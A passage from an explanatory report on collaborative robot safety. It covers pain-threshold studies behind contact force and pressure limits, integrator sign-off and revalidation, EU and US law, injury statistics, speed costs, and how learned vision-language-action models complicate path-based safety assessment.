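| Chewing muscle | 110 N/cm² | 30 N/cm² |
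| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 40 N/cm² |
| Palm (non-dominant hand) | 260 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² |
| Thigh | 250 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |
| Back of the hand (non-dominant) | 190 N/cm² | 180 N/cm² |
| Shin | 220 N/cm² | 210 N/cm² |

A group of 11 is small, but chance differences between the volunteers do not explain this pattern well. The median force that caused pain in the chewing muscle was almost the same in both studies, at 15 newtons in Mainz and 14 in the control group, but the median peak pressures were 66 and 26 newtons per square centimetre. The volunteers therefore seem to have been similarly sensitive to pain, while the laboratories seem to have calculated different pressures from similar forces.

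A rough calculation suggests that the Mainz pressures are too high. The plunger's face covers about 2 square centimetres, so 15 newtons produces an average pressure of about 8 newtons per square centimetre. The Mainz peak is nearly nine times this average, even though soft muscle should spread the load fairly evenly. In the control group, the peak was less than four times the average.

The impact tests also cast doubt on the Mainz limits. At 19 of the 29 points, the Mainz limit for clamping is higher than the Fraunhofer limit for a brief blow. If both were correct, a blow would hurt at a lower pressure than slow clamping at those points, but researchers who compare forces find the opposite. Behrens and Pliske write that they "do not believe" the Mainz limits represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend their own for future standards. They add that a South Korean study completed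 in 2019 had results similar to theirs.

The control group's pressures are also uncertain, because the film did not cover the whole plunger and the researchers had to estimate the pressure in the gaps. The disagreement is mainly about how to measure pressure, so settling it would require pressing the plunger and film against a soft material in which the true pressure is known, rather than testing more volunteers. The answer matters to integrators because they compare these limits with readings from their own film. If the control group's pressures are right, contact at the Mainz limit for any of the four soft points in the table would have hurt everyone in the group.

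### The Kyung Hee trial

*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports an impact trial on 37 men aged 19 to 32 at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. A pendulum of about 13 kilograms struck the upper arm and thigh with a metal wedge or cylinder. The researchers increased the speed from 0.8 metres per second until the subject felt pain, up to a maximum of 2 metres per second. They did not strap the arm or leg in place, so it could recoil as it would in a factory.

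This trial's force limits, again at the 75th percentile, were higher than Fraunhofer's but lower than the specification's. The wedge caused pain at a lower force than the cylinder, and the researchers doubt that one force limit per body part can cover robots of different shapes.

The researchers attribute the difference from Fraunhofer's results partly to contact area, because Fraunhofer's foam disc was smaller than their contact surfaces. Their subjects were also all young men whose limbs were free to move, and the trial cannot show how much each difference contributed. Nor is the trial wholly independent of the earlier work, since a Fraunhofer researcher co-wrote the paper. Still, even in young men with free limbs, pain began at forces below the specification's limits.

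The researchers also tried to measure pressure, but discarded the data because the film did not fully cover the contact surface and probably responded too slowly to capture the peak pressure. Pressure limits for brief impacts will therefore probably remain harder to establish than force limits.

### Should the limit be pain or injury?

One argument for setting contact limits at the onset of pain is that workers have not agreed to be struck. The volunteers in these studies signed consent forms, had insurance and could stop a test at any time. A worker hit by a robot arm while reaching for a part has none of these protections and may have to work beside the same arm the next day. Pain is also easier to study than injury, because researchers can find its threshold without deliberately injuring anyone.

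The argument against a pain limit is that pain begins well below serious injury, so the limit slows robots without preventing much harm. The Kyung Hee researchers note that the present limits may make robots too slow to be useful, and mention basing them instead on the most pain a person can bear or on the onset of injury. Small volunteer studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain begins. In the two-mass model, tripling the force limit would triple the permitted speed, but it would also put nine times as much energy into the tissue, so misjudging the robot's effective mass or the contact area would have worse consequences.

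There is much less evidence on injury than on pain. Behrens and Elkmann describe a pilot study of only the arms and hands, with groups of 14, 4 and 3 people. The researchers increased the impact speed until a bruise or swelling appeared, waiting more than a week between increases. Visual examination missed some injuries and was less reliable than magnetic resonance imaging, so a threshold based on visible bruises could be too high.

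Force alone is a poor guide to pain, as two of the recorded blows show. One peaked at 928 newtons, but the load was spread widely enough that the pressure reached only 80 newtons per square centimetre, and the volunteer rated the pain as 3. The other had a lower peak force of 292 newtons but a pressure of 366 newtons per square centimetre, and the pain rating was 4. Behrens and Elkmann suggest power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, as a measure that depends less on the object's shape.

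The gap between pain and minor injury can also be narrow. In the Mainz study, 10 of the 100 volunteers developed small bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, even though each test stopped at the first sign of pain. Bruises were rare (16 in 12,047 measurements) and appeared only from the second round of tests onwards. Repeated contact may therefore contribute to bruising, and a worker could touch the same robot many times in a shift.

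German accident insurers accept either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise, as the basis for a limit. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* requires that the strain on a person be no more than "low and tolerable" and leaves the choice between the two criteria to the risk assessment. There is too little evidence on injury to the head and trunk to justify higher limits there. The existing limits for blows to the chest and abdomen already appear to exceed the onset of pain for nearly everyone, so applying the pain criterion consistently would make robots slower than they are now.

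### Who was not tested

All three research groups tested healthy adults. Muttray and colleagues caution that their results do not readily apply to people who are ill. The Kyung Hee trial excluded anyone who took medication or had diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, although people with these conditions also work in factories. Someone who bruises easily could be injured by a load that causes a healthy volunteer only pain, and someone with nerve damage might not feel the pain that makes others pull away.

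Women are underrepresented in some of the data. The Kyung Hee trial included no women, and the Fraunhofer researchers did not test women on the chest muscle. Women had lower pain thresholds on average in the Mainz study, so contact at a limit based on both sexes together will hurt a larger share of women than of men.

It is less clear whether industrial workers differ from other people. Metalworkers had higher thresholds in the Mainz study, but Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and others. The 29 points also cover only a small part of the body, and sensitivity can vary over short distances, so a limit measured on one part of the forearm may not hold a few centimetres away.

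### Will the table change?

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept the 2016 values, although Fraunhofer had completed its final report more than five years earlier. DGUV writes that the results of the follow-up projects have gone to the relevant standards committees and "will be taken into account in the next revision", but it gives no date for new limits and does not say which of the proposed values the committees might adopt. DGUV is also updating its own guidance on power and force limiting.

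The table is in an informative annex (Annex M), so an integrator can already choose stricter limits. The case for this is strongest where a robot arm could hit the chest or abdomen, or press a small edge into soft tissue.

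## Who sets the limits, and what happens when they are wrong?

A safety controller can detect that an arm is moving faster than its speed limit, but not that the limit is too high. The integrator chooses the limits and decides whether to follow the contact values in Annex M or stricter ones. Someone also has to make sure the settings don't change unnoticed, and revise them when the work changes.

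### From a hazard to a setting

Suppose an integrator is setting up an arm to carry plastic housings from a rack to a chute, passing over a workbench where a worker sorts parts. The arm's moving parts weigh 16 kilograms, and its rounded gripper and one housing weigh 2 kilograms together.

The integrator starts with a risk assessment of this cell. The gripper could hit the worker's chest or hand as it crosses the bench, or press a hand against the bench.

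Under ISO 12100, designers first try to remove a hazard through the design itself, then add safeguards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Here, the integrator mounts the chute high enough that the arm never has to come down to the bench. A safety plane then keeps the gripper at least 12 centimetres above the bench, so it cannot trap a hand. For a blow to the chest, the two-mass contact formula gives a maximum speed of 0.63 metres per second, so the integrator sets the tool's speed limit to 0.6. Some risk remains, such as a blow to the face of a worker who bends down, and the integrator has to deal with that separately or tell the user about it.

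Estimates of probability are partly a matter of judgement. One integrator might expect the worker to lean over the bench once a week, and another every few minutes. The default performance levels in Part 2 leave less room for disagreement about how reliable the speed monitoring must be, but they don't set the speed for this bench. IBF Solutions calls the annex that lists these defaults informative, whereas *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), from the safety-switch maker IDEC, lists the annex on safety function performance as normative.

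The formula gives only a first value, which the integrator checks with the contact measurements that the 2025 edition requires. If the force at chest height exceeds the limit, the integrator lowers the speed and measures again.

### Sign-off and the record

The integrator also has to prove that the safety functions work. Verification checks each function against its specification, for example by driving the gripper towards the safety plane and confirming that the arm stops. Validation checks that the function is adequate for its intended use, for example that 12 centimetres is enough room for the worker's hand. For the robot itself, an annex to Part 1 lists suitable ways to check each design requirement. Hartmann and colleagues report that this annex has grown from 8 pages to nearly 19.

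According to Hartmann and colleagues, the robot manufacturer's instruction handbook now has to describe every safety function, including its performance level, probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), response time, and the inputs and outputs it uses. An integrator can then add up the failure rates of the scanner, logic unit and robot, and allow for the delay of each.

In the EU, a robot without a tool is an incomplete machine, so it cannot carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. Whoever completes the machine assembles the technical documentation, signs the declaration of conformity and applies the mark. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer with the same duties, so a factory that installs an arm with its own staff signs its own declaration.

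The record should describe the installation as well as the settings. In the example, it would include the speed limit, the height of the safety plane, the gripper, the housing, their combined weight, and the locations and results of the contact measurements. Without the installation details, the next engineer can't tell which changes would invalidate the limit of 0.6 metres per second.

### Passwords, checksums and revalidation

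People edit the task program often, so manufacturers typically store the safety settings separately and protect them with a password. An operator can then correct a grip position without being able to raise the speed limit.

Part 1 of the 2025 edition has a new section on setting safety parameters in software. Hartmann and colleagues write that it covers ways to verify the settings, such as checksums and identifiers. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from all the settings. If someone changes the speed limit from 600 to 800 millimetres per second, the code will almost certainly change. The integrator records the code at sign-off, and anyone can later compare it with the code on the robot's screen. Comparing codes is much quicker than checking dozens of values one by one, and it also exposes a corrupted file or a configuration copied from the wrong robot.

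A matching checksum confirms that the settings are the ones somebody approved, but not that they are the right ones. It also detects changes only in the data it was calculated from. If it covers just the safety settings, a new task program can send the gripper down beside a table edge without changing the checksum.

After a change, the integrator must work out which earlier results still apply. A new grip position inside the same housing may not affect any of them. A higher speed limit invalidates the contact measurements, and a new scanner with a slower response invalidates the separation distance. Repeating the contact measurements can take hours, so revalidation can take longer than the change.

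An attacker who changed the settings could leave every safety function working but enforcing dangerous limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, secure the robot's communication interfaces and authenticate users. It requires encrypted protocols only if the assessment finds that a threat could create a security risk. Safety signals sent over a network must also be protected against corrupted or delayed messages and against false messages that pass as genuine. The handbook must describe the robot's built-in protection and explain what the user's organisation has to do, since a password gives little protection if a factory shares it with everyone. According to IDEC, Part 2 has a new clause on cybersecurity for complete installations.

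The Machinery Regulation will make some of this a legal duty. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that manufacturers will have to identify and protect the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends, and design the machine so that interference does not create a hazardous situation. Industry groups jointly asked to delay these provisions in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), published by CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers.

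### The same settings with a different workpiece

Six months after sign-off, the factory in the example switches from plastic housings to steel brackets. Together, the gripper and one bracket weigh 6 kilograms. The bracket hangs 10 centimetres below the gripper, and one corner has an edge 1 millimetre wide and 1 centimetre long. An operator corrects the grip position in the task program, but nobody changes the safety settings.

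The table gives the results of the two-mass formula at 0.6 metres per second. The effective mass is the load plus half the arm's moving mass. The pressure limit is the illustrative figure used earlier for the hand.

| | Limit | With the housing | With the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's effective mass | — | 10 kg | 14 kg |
| Force of a blow to the chest | 280 N | 268 N | 306 N |
| Force of a blow to a free hand | 280 N | 124 N | 125 N |
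| Contact area | — | 2 cm² | 0.1 cm² |
| Pressure on the hand | 400 N/cm² | 62 N/cm² | 1,250 N/cm² |
| Gap between the bench and the lowest point | — | 12 cm | 2 cm |

The extra weight barely affects a free hand, but it pushes a blow to the chest over the limit. The edge is more dangerous, because nearly the same force now acts on a twentieth of the area. The integrator's tests of the rounded gripper are therefore little guide to the bracket. (The pressure is a rough estimate, and only for an edge too blunt to cut.)

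The bracket can also trap a hand, which the integrator had designed the cell to prevent. Two centimetres is less than the thickness of most hands. If the hand cannot move away, the formula gives a force of about 615 newtons, more than four times the clamping limit of 140 newtons.

All the safety functions still work. The arm stays below 0.6 metres per second, the gripper stays above its plane, and the emergency stop halts the arm. But the safety plane applies only to points that the integrator placed on the gripper, and none of them is at the end of the bracket. The force limit still stops the arm at the same force, regardless of the area over which that force acts.

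The safety controller may also get some calculations wrong if its load setting is out of date. Suppose the integrator set a momentum limit of 7 kilogram-metres per second, and the arm is carrying 14 kilograms at 0.6 metres per second while the controller is still set for 10 kilograms. On a simple calculation, the controller would get a momentum of 6, which is within the limit, when the true figure is 8.4. The arm might register the extra 4 kilograms as an unexplained force of about 39 newtons, but that could be too small to trigger a stop.

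A heavier load can also make the arm take longer to stop, which matters if the cell relies on a scanner. In the earlier protective separation distance example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second stopped in 0.3 seconds. If the new load raised that to 0.4 seconds, the required distance would grow from 1.09 to 1.30 metres, but the scanner would still trigger at 1.09.

No alarm sounds in any of these cases. The robot stops when a measurement breaks a stored limit or the controller detects a fault, and neither has happened. The checksum still matches the signed record because nobody changed the settings. Universal Robots warns that the safety system does not protect or monitor the end effector or its cable, so the system would not react to a loose cable either, even if the gripper lost power and dropped a bracket on someone's foot.

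To make the cell safe again, the integrator would have to enter the new load, move a monitored point to the end of the bracket and repeat the contact measurements. Limiting the arm to 0.55 metres per second would bring the blow to the chest back within its limit. The edge would require a speed limit of 0.19 metres per second, less than a third of the original speed, so covering the edge would probably be cheaper than slowing the arm. These changes will be made only if someone recognises that a new workpiece needs a new assessment.

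### Loosening the limits to raise output

Nobody in the example meant to weaken the protection, but people also do so deliberately, because limits slow the robot down. Over a move of 1.2 metres, raising the speed limit from 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second saves half a second, ignoring acceleration, or 25 minutes over a shift of 3,000 moves. With the original housing, the higher limit would also raise the force of a blow to the chest from 268 to 358 newtons, but nobody would notice unless the arm hit someone.

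A supervisor who knows the password can make this change without bypassing anything. The safety controller then enforces 0.8 metres per second as reliably as it enforced 0.6. Universal Robots warns that hazards can remain if the settings differ from those the risk assessment found necessary. The checksum would change, but that helps only if someone compares it with the record. If the supervisor also enters the new checksum in the record, an inspector would have to notice that the contact measurements were made at a lower speed to catch the change.

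Workers may also defeat a safeguard, for instance by disabling a sensor that keeps stopping the arm when nobody is in danger. Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now explicitly covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse, so manufacturers cannot assume that everyone will follow the instructions.

Designers can reduce the motive for misuse. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 series requires a "normal stop" function, for example to shut down the installation at the end of a shift without dropping the load. One purpose is to keep people from using the emergency stop for this. A scanner whose field fits the actual work area causes fewer needless stops, so workers have less reason to disable it.

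### Voluntary standards and binding law in Europe

EU legislation sets essential health and safety requirements for machinery. ISO standards are not laws, and manufacturers may meet the requirements by following a standard or in some other way. A machine that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer who takes another route has to show compliance without that presumption.

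Both parts of the 2025 standard have had this status since 7 September 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026). IBF Solutions reports that the listing had been in doubt because a European Court of Justice ruling raised a copyright question.

The listing applies to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The decision repeals the entire list on the same day, when the new robot standards will have been on it for only 135 days. The decision does not transfer them to the Regulation, and the annex that links Part 1 to European law refers to the Directive's requirements. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) had already set out which standards the European standards bodies should draft or revise for the Regulation. Manufacturers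 can keep using the two robot standards, but they will not have the presumption of conformity unless the standards are also listed under the Regulation.

The Regulation first set the changeover for 14 January 2027, and a correction moved it to 20 January. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from a German testing organisation, explains that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two laws. A machine must comply with the Directive if it reaches the market by 19 January, and with the Regulation if it arrives later.

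Under the Regulation, a later physical or digital change to a machine is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. The steel bracket meets the first two conditions if the integrator planned only for plastic housings. The third is open to argument, because a new guard around the bench would probably count as a significant measure, but a lower speed limit might not. Even if the law does not require a new conformity assessment, the old contact measurements are still invalid.

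### Safety components that learn

The Machinery Regulation lets manufacturers assess many machines themselves, but six categories require third-party assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and another is machines with such systems built in. Software counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function and is sold separately.

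Whether the rule applies therefore depends on what the learned software does. If a neural network chooses which housing to pick up and conventional safety functions limit the arm, the network does not ensure a safety function. A network that the arm relies on to detect the worker and trigger a stop may well ensure one.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition. A narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning after installation, not networks frozen after training. Gowling WLG takes a broader view, writing that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need third-party certification. The broad reading seems to suit the rule's purpose better, because a frozen network can fail to detect a person too. Gowling WLG adds that learning machinery must stay within defined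 limits however its behaviour changes.

In July 2026 the European Union amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Machinery no longer falls directly under most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article, criticises the result as a "two-year limbo" without AI-specific protection. Workers will have to wait for those requirements, but leaving machinery under the AI Act would not have brought them into force sooner, because the same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational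 risks in Europe, notes that the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. How much protection workers eventually gain or lose depends on the text the Commission writes.

### Outside the EU

The United States has adopted ISO 10218 as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which is also voluntary and replaces the 2012 edition. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has long had no regulation specific to robots. It relies largely on general machine-safety rules and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. After an accident, R15.06 can help show which hazards the industry recognised and how an employer could have reduced them.

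The legal force of robot safety standards varies in other countries. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* says some countries require robots to comply with ISO 10218-1 or a national equivalent. It lists Canada among those that have adopted the standard, and Brazil, Japan, South Korea and China among those that refer to it. The list predates the standard's 2025 edition, so an integrator has to check which edition applies where the robot will work.

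## Do the limits prevent injuries, and what do they cost in speed?

Accident records cannot yet show whether limits on speed, force and distance prevent injuries. Few of the recorded accidents clearly involved a robot working under such limits, and the studies lack data on how many hours people spent near robots. The loss of speed is easier to estimate and depends mainly on how close people come to the arm and how long they stay there.

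### Who gets hurt, and when

Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved (*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023). Suresh, Konda and colleagues used a similar search on work injury claims to Ohio's state insurer (*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, 2026). Lee, Shin and Lim collected government statistics and investigation reports for Korea (*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, 2021).

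| Study | Period | Count | Fenced or collaborative | What people were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | Mostly traditional robots; 10 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain | 24 deaths during maintenance |
| Lee and colleagues | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Not separated | 46% operation, 43% maintenance, 11% installation or preparation |
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 150 caged, 336 uncaged, 590 unknown | Not classified by task |

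Of the 41 robot-related deaths in the United States, 34 involved stationary robots and 7 involved mobile ones. In 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Where the description specified the type of maintenance, it was usually a short job such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. In a case federal investigators examined in 1984, a robot arm struck a worker who had entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power.

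A fence gives little protection to someone working inside it. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guarding the cell and, while someone works inside, shutting off all power and locking the switch so nobody can restart the robot. The contact limits for collaborative robots would not have been the obvious way to prevent most of these deaths.

The Korean accidents follow a similar pattern. Many of those classed as "operation" happened during irregular jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. Just over half of all the accidents involved crushing or trapping, and 36% were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31%), but the head and face, which have the strictest force limits, accounted for 24% of injuries.

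Lee and colleagues give unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 accidents. An accident classified this way can still stem from a design problem. For example, if a machine jams every hour, somebody will eventually reach in without stopping it.

Most of the Ohio injuries were much less serious. In 85% of claims the worker needed only medical care or was off work for a week or less, and the median cost was $532. Speed and force limits are most relevant to the 41% of claims in which an object struck the worker (301) or equipment caught or compressed the worker (144), though the object was not necessarily the robot arm. Another 21% were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 11% were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases the robot had no power at the time.

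*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024), an analysis of reports to OSHA, describes more severe injuries. Suresh and colleagues give its total as 77 cases from 2015 to 2022. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, measures to reduce finger amputations, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, hands and fingers.

### Why no study isolates the effect of the limits

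The Ohio study classifies 76% of its claims as "collaborative". The researchers used this label for applications such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, based on descriptions of one to three sentences. It does not mean that the arm had force limits or that anyone had approved it for use without a fence, so the figure does not show that collaborative robots cause most robot injuries. Welders and workers in related trades filed more claims than any other occupation. The "uncaged" group is just as mixed, and includes a guided vehicle whose wheel ran over a worker's hand.

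Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Claims may also have fallen because fewer people worked near robots or because newer machines jammed less often. The data also end in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. There would be much stronger evidence that the limits prevent injuries if claims fell more at sites that adopted them than at similar sites that did not.

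Layne's data end in 2017, only a year after ISO/TS 15066 introduced its contact limits, so nearly all the deaths happened before those limits existed. There were 7 to 9 deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot may therefore have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many robots American workers were near.

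Serious injuries are also too rare for even a large effect to show up quickly. The 77 severe injuries in the OSHA reports amount to about 10 a year. Suppose that a tenth of those, or one a year, involved collaborative robots, and that better limits halved the risk. Over a decade there would be about 5 such injuries instead of 10. But even if the limits had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing 5 or fewer in a decade. Minor injuries are more common, so a difference would show up sooner, but workers often do not report them.

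The records also miss some cases. Layne expects the keyword search missed deaths whose descriptions used other words, such as "manipulator". The Ohio insurer does not cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and may have many robots. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, a blog post about investigations of workplace deaths, argues that a standard classification of robot injuries would help investigators find such injuries. Suresh and colleagues propose recording the robot's model number. To test the limits, researchers would also need the robot's settings at the time of the injury and the hours people spent within its reach.

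### How many robots really work beside people?

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues give the number of collaborative robots in use, so their counts cannot give a rate per collaborative robot. The worldwide figure of 400,000 installations a year covers all industrial robots. The Ohio figures cover only robots involved in injuries, so they do not show what share of all robots work without a cage.

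An exact count of collaborative arms sold would not measure people's exposure to moving robots. A factory can put such an arm behind a fence or run it at night with nobody nearby, and the count would miss larger robots in collaborative applications. A useful survey would have to count installations and ask how often people come within reach while the robot is moving.

In some robot cells, counting every working hour as close collaboration would greatly overstate exposure and make the injury rate look too low. Two of the cells that Lee and colleagues examined are examples. In one, a robot assembled smartphone camera modules less than 2 metres from a worker, with no barrier between them. In the other, a robot handled metal mould cores less than 1.5 metres from a worker. In both cells, the robot and the worker interacted when the worker loaded or unloaded parts.

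### What keeping a distance costs

In the trial by Faroni and colleagues described earlier, a robot that slowed down near people took either the shortest paths or paths planned around the person. The average speeds allow an estimate of the time lost to slowdowns.

| | Shortest path | Planned around the person |
|---|---|---|
| Measured time | 166 s | 135 s |
| Average share of normal speed | 79% | 91% |
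| Estimated time without slowdowns | 131 s | 123 s |
| Estimated cost of slowdowns | 35 s | 12 s |

Keeping a distance made the task an estimated 27% longer with the first planner and 10% longer with the second. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the measured time by the average share of normal speed. A fully compliant cell might lose more time, because the researchers may have left the person's walking speed out of the distance calculation while the robot was moving.

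If the next job can't start until both the person and the robot finish, the robot's lost seconds delay production only when the robot finishes last. The people in the trial needed 115 seconds for their own work with the first planner and 109 with the second, and the robot took longer both times, so under that condition every slowdown would have delayed production. If the person had needed 170 seconds, the robot could have taken 166 without causing a delay.

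A larger safety margin can also cause more failed runs, in which the planner finds no path or the robot has to make a safety stop. Faroni and colleagues simulated a simple three-joint arm near a stationary person and raised the margin from 20 to 50 centimetres. The share of failed runs rose from 10% to 33% with the shortest-path planner, and from 1.5% to 17% with the planner that accounted for the person. Better sensors can therefore save production time, because measuring the person's position more precisely permits a smaller margin.

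A robot loses less time when it can choose among jobs. When the simulated arm could choose among 20 destinations, planning around the person roughly halved its average time, because the arm could often pick a destination that required no slowdown. In the real trial, the improvement was only 19%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to people in the real cell moving in ways that the simple prediction method did not predict.

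Pupa and colleagues also ran their experiment without letting the robot look for a new path. When the person came very close, the arm stopped until the person left. The researchers did not compare completion times because the result would depend on how long the person stood there. Any general claim about how much separation monitoring slows production has the same problem. A visitor who passes through for 5 seconds every 10 minutes stops the robot for less than 1% of production time, but a worker whose bench is inside the stopping distance can stop it for most of a shift.

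Fixed zones make the position of the bench especially important. In the keypoint-tracking experiment described earlier, a zone measured from the robot's base had to extend 0.8 metres farther than a distance measured from the moving arm. Someone who walked straight in and out at 1.6 metres per second would spend one extra second in the larger zone. But someone working at a bench in that extra 0.8 metres would keep the robot stopped the whole time they were there.

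### What limiting force costs

Force limiting avoids many of these stops but can restrict speed all the time. The next table uses the earlier two-mass contact model and 10-kilogram effective mass to show how long the arm would take to travel 1.2 metres, ignoring acceleration. The last column gives the distance from a person at which the separation-monitoring example would allow the same speed. These are calculations, not measured cycle times.

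| Contact that sets the limit | Highest speed | Time for 1.2 m | Distance at which separation monitoring allows the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 1.36 m/s | 0.9 s | 1.43 m |
| Free chest | 0.63 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.78 m |
| Trapped hand | 0.16 m/s | 7.5 s | 0.46 m |
| Trapped face | 0.08 m/s | 15 s | 0.41 m |

Trapping slows the robot far more than any other hazard. If the integrator redesigns the cell so that the arm can't trap a hand, and the next strictest limit is for a blow to the chest, the same movement takes 1.9 seconds instead of 7.5. That could justify the cost of moving a fixture or raising a chute. The actual speed limits for a trapped hand may be even lower, because the forces in the contact tests described earlier were often higher than the model predicts.

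The last column shows where each method is faster. With a limit based on the chest, force limiting allows a higher speed when the person is closer than 0.78 metres, and separation monitoring allows a higher speed beyond that. An application can use both, so that the arm slows to an acceptable contact speed instead of stopping when somebody approaches.

If a firm has to choose one method, the time people spend near the robot matters most. Suppose separation monitoring lets an arm move at 1 metre per second but stops it when someone comes too close. The arm would cover more distance than one always limited to 0.63 metres per second if it were stopped less than 37% of the time. It would cover more than one limited to 0.16 metres per second if it were stopped less than 84% of the time.

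Speed limits lengthen only the time an arm spends travelling, so the same limit could be a minor inconvenience in one factory and make a robot too slow to be useful in another. At half speed, an arm that travels for 2 seconds and drives screws for 18 would need 22 seconds instead of 20, an increase of 10%. A packing robot that travels for 18 seconds and grips for 2 would need 38 seconds, nearly twice as long.

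### Are the limits too strict?

Pupa and colleagues write that simply applying the safety rules can make a robot very inefficient. They call the usual form of separation monitoring overly conservative because it slows the arm even when the arm is moving away from the person. This criticism is fair for fixed zones, but the distance formula counts only movement that closes the gap between robot and person. A firm can recover some of the lost speed with better sensors and control, without changing the limit.

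The force limits are harder to work around. A firm that wants a person and a robot arm to work quickly on the same part has to allow contact between them, and may find that the permitted speed is too low to justify buying the robot. It may also have to repeat hours of measurements whenever the tool changes. Some firms will put up a fence and lose the flexibility they wanted, while others will keep doing the job by hand.

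Keeping the job manual also carries a risk of injury. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study that linked exposure to robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. If a strict contact limit stops a firm from automating heavy lifting, it may prevent a few bruises but leave workers with back injuries. Neither the German study nor the Ohio data show how often the limits lead a firm to abandon a robot.

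A firm that needs speed can use separation monitoring or a fence instead of force limiting, and a collaborative arm can still run fast when nobody is near. These options work well when people only bring parts or remove finished products. They are much less helpful to a small workshop that lacks the floor space for a fence or the money for certified sensors. A fence also has to be opened for maintenance, when many of the recorded deaths occurred.

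The limits are therefore most restrictive for tasks that need the arm to move fast while a person is within its reach. A mistake by the program is also most likely to hurt someone in those tasks, so the loss of speed alone is a weak argument for relaxing the limits. A stronger argument would need a comparison of injuries and output at similar workplaces with different limits. Anyone making it would also have to decide whether the limits should protect workers from pain or only from injury.

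## Do the limits still hold when a learned model moves the robot?

A fixed task program repeats the same movements in every cycle, so an integrator can find the places where the arm might hit or trap someone and measure the contact there. A learned model works out each movement as it goes. The safety controller still enforces limits on speed, position and force, because it works from the joint sensors regardless of where a command came from. But an integrator who chose those limits by studying a fixed path can no longer assume the arm will follow it.

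### What changes without a fixed path

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the housing in the chute", and produces movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model outputs several steps at a time, each consisting of a small change in the gripper's position and angle, plus a command for the gripper. Nobody writes the path in advance, and a slightly different image can lead to a different path.

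If a learned model took over the arm from the earlier example, which carried plastic housings over a workbench, the speed limit and safety plane would still hold. But the integrator measured contact at chest height because the arm's path crossed the bench there. The model might swing the arm past the worker's face or press the worker's hand against the rack, and the old measurements would be a poor guide to the force in either case. The contact tests on four robots showed that even a small change of position can alter the force considerably.

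The integrator could add safety planes until the arm can reach only places they have assessed, but this gives up some of the flexibility they wanted from the model. Otherwise they have to set the speed for the worst contact the arm could make anywhere. If that is a trapped hand, the speed limit is only about a quarter of the limit for a blow to the chest.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls this conflict between flexible behaviour and safety certification one of the core barriers to using such models in industry. It treats whether safety-certified control layers can constrain these models as an open question.

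### A learned robot on a working production line

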